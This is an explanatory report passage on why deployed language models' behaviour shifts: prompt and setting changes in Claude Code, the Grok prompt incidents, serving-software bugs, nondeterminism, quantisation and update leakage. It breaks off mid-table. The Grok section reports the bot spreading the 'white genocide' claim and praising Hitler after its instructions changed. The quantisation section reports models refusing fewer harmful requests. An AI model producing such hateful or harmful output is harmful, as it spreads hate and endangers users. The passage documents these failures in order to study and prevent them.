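The lower effort setting and the caching fault were both live from 26 March to 7 April. None of the three changes was live from 10 to 16 April, and then the word limits took effect. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints together suggested a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it could not tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Many employees were not using the exact version that customers had.

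Outside evidence broadly supports Anthropic's account. Stella Laurenzo, a user, audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had started editing code before studying it and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ judges that these symptoms closely match the three causes, although Anthropic has not confirmed every claim in the audit. However, one user suspected that Anthropic had trimmed idle sessions mainly to cut its own costs, and another reported that the word limits were still in the prompt after their announced removal.

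### Grok in May and July 2025

The Claude Code changes made a system less competent, whereas two changes to Grok's instructions altered the opinions it expressed in public. When someone tags @grok in a post on X, xAI's software gives the model its instructions and the post, then publishes the answer as a reply.

#### The unauthorised change in May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the Grok reply bot's system prompt without permission, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes, according to Czopek (2025), *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. A user who asked about a baseball pitcher's salary got a reply about attacks on white farmers. These replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's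 *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it said that this change had "circumvented" the process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Better evaluations would not have helped unless something forced the change to go through them. There had been a warning in February, when an employee who had not asked for confirmation told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

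#### The restored instructions in July

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI published an explanation that weekend, which the Dutch web page *groks instructies* reproduces in full. The company wrote that it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its text, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly added deprecated instructions to Grok's prompt, where they remained for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day.

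xAI then ran ablations on the added text and blamed three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. If a thread already contained hate speech, instructions to match its tone and keep people engaged would push Grok toward more of the same. xAI concluded that Grok had put this ahead of its core values.

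xAI also wrote that it normally evaluates and red-teams the complete @grok system, including the bot's special prompt, against the range of personas found on X. Its statement does not explain how the update got past those checks, or whether it went through them at all. In a letter published by the office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked whether xAI had followed a different process for its May and July updates and whether its evaluations had shown any warning signs.

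#### What remains disputed

xAI had also changed the prompt it published on GitHub that week. The new version told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Reports differ on whether this happened over the holiday weekend or on Monday 7 July, but either date is earlier than the code update or close to it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links Grok's behaviour to this published change and reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday 8 July. xAI's later explanation does not mention the line.

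The timing gives some support to xAI's explanation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints of conservative bias after the published change, such as Grok's claim that electing more Democrats would be harmful. The praise of Hitler came after the code update. On 12 July, xAI added a new line allowing politically incorrect answers, so the company evidently did not regard such permission as the main cause.

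Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which fits poorly with the explanation that Grok was echoing other people's posts. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it, so the public record was incomplete and outsiders could not check which instructions Grok had received.

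The New York Times came closest to an independent test. It gave Grok xAI's historical prompts through the API and asked it 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

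This test shows that the published prompts could shift Grok's politics on their own, but not that they could make it praise Hitler. To separate the causes, someone would have to replay the threads of 8 July to the same model with the published change alone, the deprecated instructions alone, both, or neither. xAI simulated the threads to confirm its repair, but its statement contains no results from such a comparison. Restoring the deprecated instructions was probably the main cause, and the published change may have contributed.

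A later change to Grok was even harder to trace. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked Grok 4 to assess a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science in October 2025, the web version gave it scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later, the web scores ranged only from 70 to 75 and averaged 71, while the API average stayed at 24.8. xAI had announced no new version. A changed system prompt is a likely explanation, but the company published nothing to confirm it.

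### How far small prompt changes move behaviour

Researchers have measured this sensitivity by changing the wording of a prompt while keeping its meaning. In the best-known result, which is also one of the most extreme, Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as spacing, capitals and separators, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, moved by up to 76 percentage points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a more typical figure from the same research, a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5. More capable models tend to be less sensitive to format but are still affected by it, according to the research reviewed in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026).

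Paraphrasing a prompt can still have large effects on newer models in some tasks. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested three models by having them simulate 224 people who inject drugs, each under two housing conditions, and then repeating the simulation with a paraphrased prompt. It checked whether housing still changed each outcome in the same direction. For overdoses, the direction stayed the same in every case with DeepSeek v3.2, but in only 49.1 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.1 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. For injecting in public, Claude was perfectly consistent and DeepSeek was the least consistent of the three, at 74.6 percent. Ordinary randomness may account for some of the mismatches, but no model was robust on every outcome.

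How much a change in wording seems to matter depends as much on the test as on the model. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares three wordings of the same instructions for models that play the participants in behavioural studies. Across the three wordings, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 1.3 points on one study and by 13.3 on another. An operator that tested only on the first study would conclude that the wording hardly mattered.

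Repeating a test does not reliably expose the problem either. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pick the 20 most important genes from the same data, using two similar prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list every time they received one prompt but a very different list for the other. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been legitimate. Still, consistent answers to one prompt are poor evidence that a model will still work well after the prompt is edited.

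Safety filters that use language models have the same weakness. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that rewording the moderation policy given to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, cut its false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97 to 49 percent. For Gemma-2-9B, another small model, swapping only the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" raised the share of violations it missed on an ethics benchmark from 6 to 46 percent. Larger commercial filters may be steadier, but an operator should not assume that rewording a policy will leave a filter's decisions unchanged.

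Sensitivity to wording also makes it harder to compare an old version with a new one. Paraphrasing a prompt can change which of two models scores higher, according to a study of 20 models and 39 tasks reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting the worst and best accuracy across equivalent wordings alongside the usual single score. An operator could then see whether an apparent improvement is larger than the variation caused by phrasing.

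### Why combinations go untested

Every setting that can be on or off doubles the number of possible configurations, so ten settings give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Offering them with three models gives 3,072. Real settings such as reasoning effort often have more than two values, which raises the number further. If one evaluation took two hours, running it on 1,024 configurations in sequence would take 85 days, while all three Claude Code problems began and ended within 47 days. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

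Operators therefore test a small selection, which can miss faults that appear in only a few configurations. Suppose a fault occurs only when four of the ten settings have particular values. The other six can vary freely, so the fault appears in 2⁶ = 64 of the 1,024 configurations, or one in sixteen. A tester who tries ten configurations at random has about a 52 percent chance of missing it. The caching fault was somewhat like this because it also depended on a combination of conditions. It needed an idle session, and either of two experiments could help to hide it.

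Software testers can do better by covering every pair of settings. For ten on/off settings, six well-chosen configurations cover all four combinations of every pair. This can expose a fault that depends on two settings but may miss one that depends on four. This method works best when a test clearly passes or fails. A language model may become only slightly worse, so the operator needs to run many prompts on each configuration.

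Ablation can find harmful lines in a system prompt with relatively few evaluations. A ten-line prompt requires eleven, one with the full prompt and one with each line removed. Because the other lines stay in place, the method can catch an instruction that does harm only in combination, as Anthropic's word limits did. It can fail when either of two lines is enough to cause the same harm. When one is removed, the other still causes the harm, so the score barely changes and the tester wrongly concludes that both lines are harmless.

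## How a change to the serving software can corrupt output

Answers can get worse even when the weights and the input text stay the same, because the serving software carries out the model's arithmetic and chooses each token. Operators change this software often, usually to make it faster or cheaper to run, and expect the answers to stay as good.

### From scores to tokens

At each step of a reply, a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens or more. The serving software converts the scores z into probabilities p with a formula called softmax:

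pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the choices are. If three tokens score 5, 4 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. A temperature of 0.5 favours the highest-scoring token more strongly, giving probabilities of 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

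At higher temperatures, the software shortens the list of tokens before drawing one at random. Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p keeps a varying number. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the earlier ibuprofen example, this raises the probability of "check" from 0.90 to about 0.905. The software then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "check" if the number is below 0.905.

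Large models make this harder because they do not fit on one chip. Anthropic splits each Claude model across tens of chips or more, so the token probabilities are spread across chips too. To find the most probable tokens, the chips have to exchange data and sort it together, which takes time. On Google's TPUs, Anthropic therefore used an approximate version of top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones. Those mistakes should hardly matter, since the software almost never picks such tokens.

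### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

#### Short requests on long-context servers

The routing fault mentioned earlier began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's router started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (spreading work across servers) sent many more short requests to those servers. The share of misrouted requests, at first 0.8 percent, peaked at 16 percent on 31 August.

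The fault affected some users far more than others. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, their follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent of the total. On Google's Vertex AI they stayed below 0.0004 percent, so a customer who tested Claude there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

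#### Corrupted tokens

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

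#### The missing top token

The third fault began with a difference in numerical precision. Anthropic calculates token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. To save time, the compiler (which translates code into instructions for the chip) may convert some steps to fp32 and leave others in bf16.

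If "check" has a probability of 0.3012 and "ask" has 0.3008, "check" ranks first in fp32. In bf16, both round to 0.30078125, so a step that uses bf16 treats them as tied and may pick "ask". One step may also record the highest probability as 0.3012 in fp32, and the next may keep only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least 0.3012. No token meets that threshold, so the software discards even "check", the most likely token.

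In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to mixed precision. They rewrote the sampling code to fix it and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. They deployed the new code on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic's account gives both dates).

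The workaround had also hidden a second error, in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token. If "check" had a probability of 0.90 and was left out, "ask" would get about 95 percent of the remaining probability, and the reply would probably still make sense. In program code, where often only one token is correct, the same omission can break the program.

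The error was hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A small program that reproduced it on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the error in Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the error. Anthropic never reproduced the error in Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too, as a precaution.

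Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which turned out to be much faster than it had once been, and moved some other steps to fp32. Even this fix changed behaviour slightly, because it could alter which tokens just passed the top-p threshold. Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

#### Why Anthropic took so long to find them

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not change its final answer on a benchmark. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, and engineers often needed those conversations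 to reproduce a fault.

The three faults also produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. The first public diagnosis was incomplete. Anthropic's status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved faults on 9 September but did not mention the corrupted tokens. In the notices, Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate the faults.

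Anthropic's main remedies were more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluation of the live system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one critic, Mike Hearn, thought the company was relying on the wrong tool. He pointed to an apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct result. He has a point, since a program can compare approximate top-k with exact top-k directly, without judging the quality of any answer. But a simple test could have missed the bug. To catch it, the test would have had to run on TPUs, at the affected batch sizes and with the surrounding operations in place.

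### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

An earlier fault at OpenAI was much easier to spot, because ChatGPT began to produce nonsense on 20 February 2024. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) quotes a reply containing the phrase "grape-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug into the inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on a GPU. These kernels returned wrong results on certain GPU configurations, and the model picked slightly wrong numbers for its tokens.

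OpenAI announced an investigation on its status page at 11:40 p.m., said seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and reported the next morning that ChatGPT was working normally again. OpenAI and Anthropic had both broken the arithmetic that selects tokens, but Anthropic's fault left most answers readable and lasted more than a week.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

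Serving software can also change a model's answers even when nothing is broken. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts at 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A server normally processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU kernels divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same question can therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is busy. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

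*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, shows that serving software can change a model's output. The company sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, which should always give the same answer, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

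This stability makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, ordinary serving software finished 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the stable version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported a smaller slowdown of about 34 percent. Most operators accept the noise instead, although it makes two versions of a model harder to compare.

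Changing the hardware setup or batch size can have a large effect on test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most probable token. At one point in a response, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, but under a different configuration "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. For a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the 12 combinations of 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32. AIME has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in bf16 was 1.04 points.

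Switching to another serving program can do more damage, mostly through hidden settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five serving programs and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Many scores differed by less than a point, but the small DeepSeek model solved 78.47 percent of school mathematics problems on the reference implementation and 61.87 percent on Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

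Two of Ollama's default settings explained most of that gap. Ollama added an extra start token to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which lowers accuracy in mathematics because solutions have to repeat the same numbers. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points.

After matching the settings, Pape and colleagues still found smaller numerical effects that raised some scores and lowered others. One program, LMDeploy, broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily. When the researchers made it break ties as the reference did, the DeepSeek model's score on a science test fell by 3.54 points, or seven questions out of 198. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) differed by 8.9 points between programs. An operator's safety results from one serving program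 may therefore not hold if it deploys the model on another.

Even a change within one serving program can alter many of a model's answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing only the code for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, changed the output text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Different text is often just as good, so these figures measure instability and are weak evidence about quality.

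### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A 4-bit version rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter as much space as a 16-bit original. Operators can quantise a model after training, which makes it a cheap way to cut costs.

Rounding to 8 bits seems to do little harm on average. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three small models on 307,900 multiple-choice decisions. Accuracy differed by at most 0.018 percentage points, but the preferred answer changed in about 1 percent of cases.

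A model quantized to 4 bits can keep its quality but refuse fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It scored quality by how closely an answer resembled a reference text. In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The table shows four of these, with changes in percentage points.

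| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |

An operator that checked quality first and tested safety only if something looked wrong would have approved all four. Other formats did much better, and none of the six models lost its refusals in this way under Q4_K_M, another widely used 4-bit format.

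But quantisation does not always weaken refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) used a different tool to make 4-bit versions of three small models. Llama 3.2 3B had refused less in Kadadekar's test, but Kaya's 4-bit version complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, 34.8 percent compared with 45.0 percent. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe only when Kaya forced it to start its reply with the first few words of a compliant answer. It then continued into harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original.

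Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Randomly shuffling the rounding errors raised refusals in some cases and lowered them in others, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift in refusals. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. It also means that safe results for one 4-bit version don't establish that another is safe.

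All of these models are far smaller than those behind the major chatbots, and how far the results apply to larger models is uncertain. The results also do not show that operators secretly quantise their models. Anthropic has said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

### The same model from different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host the model, each with its own hardware and serving software. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition 32 times per host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3 percent for most hosts, 80 percent for Microsoft Azure and 36.7 percent for a heavily compressed version from CompactifAI.

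Nothing was wrong with the weights, but Azure had been running an old version of its serving software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even when the customer had asked for high. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's score rose to 93.3 percent.

Differences between hosts persisted into 2026. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of the same model and found a range of 4.8 points on a combined quality score. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) used eight models to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. Each model classified each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. Even at temperature zero, only 26 to 92 percent of sentences, depending on the model, got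 the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts, so choosing one host would not have removed it. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels never varied.

Some developers now test the companies that host their models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, investigated reports of odd benchmark scores and found widespread differences between its own API and those of other hosts. Many of the odd scores came from wrong temperature or top-p settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. In April 2026 the company published a set of tests for hosts, including long mathematics problems that expose faults short benchmarks miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, so running it after every small change to the serving software would cause long delays.

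## Why average scores hide what changed between two versions

An operator that changes any component usually runs the old and new versions on the same questions and compares their total scores. The totals can stay almost equal while many individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

### Negative flips

Suppose that both versions answer 1,000 questions, with these results:

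| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 720 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 |

A rise in accuracy from 80 to 81 percent on a 1,000-question test can hide 170 changed answers, with 90 corrected and 80 that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Those 80 are called negative flips, and their share of all questions, here 8 percent, is the negative flip rate. The 90 corrections don't help a user who depended on one of the 80 answers that are now wrong.

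The usual statistical test for such data is McNemar's test, from 1947. It is a paired test, meaning that it compares the two versions question by question. It ignores the 830 questions that both versions got right or both got wrong, because they say nothing about which version is more accurate. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the other 170 would be as likely to improve as to worsen, like a coin toss. The test divides the difference by its typical size under chance:

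z = (90 − 80) / √(90 + 80) ≈ 0.77.

Chance rarely produces a z value above 2 or below −2, so this one-point gain could easily be luck. If 15 answers had improved and 5 had worsened, accuracy would also have risen by one point, but z would be 10/√20 ≈ 2.24 and the gain would probably be real. Both cases can produce the same two totals, so the totals alone are not enough to tell them apart.

McNemar's test uses only the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so 80 new errors scattered over many subjects give the same result as 80 new errors about drug doses. It also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue that such changes matter because users may have learned to work around a model's familiar mistakes. Their wider measure counts every wrong answer that differs from the old version's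 answer. If the new version gave a different wrong answer to 40 of the 110 questions that both versions got wrong, the rate would be 12 percent instead of 8.

Echterhoff and colleagues also looked for negative flips in real updates, such as the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They fine-tuned the old and new models for the same tasks in the same way and found negative flips across a range of tasks. They then trained an add-on to imitate the new model where the add-on's own predictions were correct and the old model where they were not, which reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent.

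### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. On a harder counting task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6 to 48.2 percent, but 77.2 percent of its answers changed.

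Much of GPT-4's decline on prime numbers came from a change in how it responded to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The March version gave the reasoning, but the June version usually gave only its answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6 percent.

The programming result was more controversial. The share of GPT-4's programs that were "directly executable" fell from 52 to 10 percent, a drop that *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) still cites as evidence of drift. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the June version had merely started adding text that was not code, and that Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code was correct. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), much of the added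 text was Markdown backticks, which set off code in a chat window.

A reader's comment on the critics' newsletter, AI Snake Oil (2023), pointed out that "directly executable" code had to pass its tests. With the extra marks removed, GPT-4's score rose from 50 to 70 percent between the two versions. The critics had therefore misunderstood the scoring, although they had identified the cause correctly. GPT-4's code had apparently improved, but it would still have failed for a customer whose software ran the output unedited. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

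Some answers change even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions twice, and that its answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. At a rate of 7 percent, 70 of the 1,000 answers in the example above would change without an update. Later studies have also found drift. In a study published in 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of these drift studies specifies the smallest change it could reliably detect.

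### Changes outside an update's intended scope

Operators want an update to change some answers, so a count of all changes cannot show whether it went wrong. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, count only the changes outside the update's intended scope. Before training, the developer declares a change envelope, the set of inputs that the update should affect, such as medical questions. The developer also publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the definition, so that nobody can redraw the envelope afterwards. Leakage is the share of inputs outside the envelope on which the new version makes a different decision:

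leakage = P(decision changes | input is outside the envelope).

An operator can measure leakage using only the outputs of both versions, without knowing the correct answers. Leakage includes unexpected improvements, such as a medical update that makes legal answers better when the developer never declared that it would affect them.

Usama and Qadir tested the idea mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They counted the most probable option letter as the model's decision. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated some tests on other models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The updates imitated requests a business might make. One trained the model on 2,000 medical questions, another on 2,000 legal ones, and a third taught it to classify science and technology news as business. A fourth edited 400 facts. Most runs used LoRA, which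 trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Others retrained every weight or used reinforcement learning.

#### How far the updates leaked

The medical update to Qwen changed the answers to 22.1 percent of the medical questions, which were 18.4 percent of all questions. It also changed the answers to 9.9 percent of the other questions. Out of 10,000 questions, that is about 407 changes inside the envelope, where the developer wanted them, and 808 outside it, so only a third were inside. For the medical, legal and news updates trained with LoRA, the share of changes inside the envelope ranged from about 7 to 36 percent.

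Average accuracy barely reflected how many answers changed. Outside the envelope, the medical update raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.1 points, but 7.7 percent of answers switched between right and wrong. About 4.4 percent became right and 3.3 percent became wrong. A further 2.2 percent changed from one wrong answer to another. Across the medical and legal updates to both main models, accuracy outside the envelope moved by at most 1.3 points, while 7 to 13 percent of answers switched between right and wrong. Similarly, in ten fine-tuned models published by other developers, 6 to 14 percent of decisions changed, while accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the base model's.

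The news update did more obvious damage. In its training data, business was always option C and science and technology always option D, so the model partly learned to choose the letter C. More than 80 percent of the answers that changed outside the envelope switched to C, and accuracy there fell by 7 to 11 points. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, Qwen's leakage fell from 21.8 to 7.9 percent.

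Similarity to the update's training data predicted little better than chance which answers outside the envelope would change. For the medical and legal updates, a much better predictor was how close the old model had been to choosing a different option. A tester who adds questions only on topics near the update could therefore miss most of these changes.

#### Anchoring and its cost

Across 256 trained versions, leakage closely followed how far training had shifted the model's option probabilities outside the envelope (a rank correlation of 0.94). Anchoring limits this shift directly. During training, the developer also gives the model ordinary prompts without correct answers, and penalises it for departing from the old model's probabilities:

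total loss = task loss + β × divergence from the old model on the anchor prompts.

Training minimises the total loss, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its old answers. Setting β to 10 cut the medical update's leakage from 9.9 to 1.4 percent on Qwen and from 15.9 to 2.5 percent on Llama. It cut the news update's leakage from 21.8 to 1.1 percent on Qwen and from 30.5 to 2.0 percent on Llama. Usama and Qadir also tried gentler training, mixing in the old model's answers, and penalising changes on the training prompts themselves. For the news update, these alternatives either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change.

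The ordinary update raised Qwen's accuracy on medical questions by 2.8 points, while the anchored versions raised it by only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring caused no such loss in Llama, and both models kept the much larger change in news labels. Anchoring also suppresses useful side effects, such as the 1.1 points that Qwen had gained outside the envelope. It worked less well on Mistral-7B, from a third model family, where leakage mostly stayed too high.

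When leakage is low enough, an operator can certify the update by ruling out leakage above a chosen limit, with a known risk of error. If an update changed 2 percent of decisions outside the envelope, the chance of seeing no change in 149 random inputs there would be 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05. So 149 unchanged decisions are enough to rule out 2 percent leakage at a 5 percent risk of error.

An operator that checks repeatedly and stops at the first good result needs a stricter test, because each check gives the update another chance to pass by luck. In a simulation of updates with leakage exactly at the limit, a test designed for a single check wrongly approved 33 percent of them when it was repeated every five samples. Usama and Qadir used tests that allow for repeated checks, and certified most anchored updates at a 5 percent limit after a few hundred to a few thousand inputs.

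But leakage is also an average, so it can hide concentrated damage. One anchored fact-editing update changed only 5.3 percent of Qwen's decisions outside the update's envelope, but it changed about 90 percent of the answers on neighbouring facts, which it should have left alone. Leakage also accumulates over successive updates. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19.0 percent of Qwen's decisions outside all four envelopes had changed, as had 41.1 percent of Llama's. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3 percent for Qwen and 5.8 percent for Llama.

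#### Why open-ended chat could not be certified

This method cannot certify leakage below the rate at which an unchanged model's outputs differ between runs. Usama and Qadir measured that rate by changing only the batch size, which slightly alters the rounding. The table compares this rate with the effect of the medical and news updates on both main models.

| Output | Unchanged model, different batch size | Ordinary update | Anchored update |
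|---|---|---|---|
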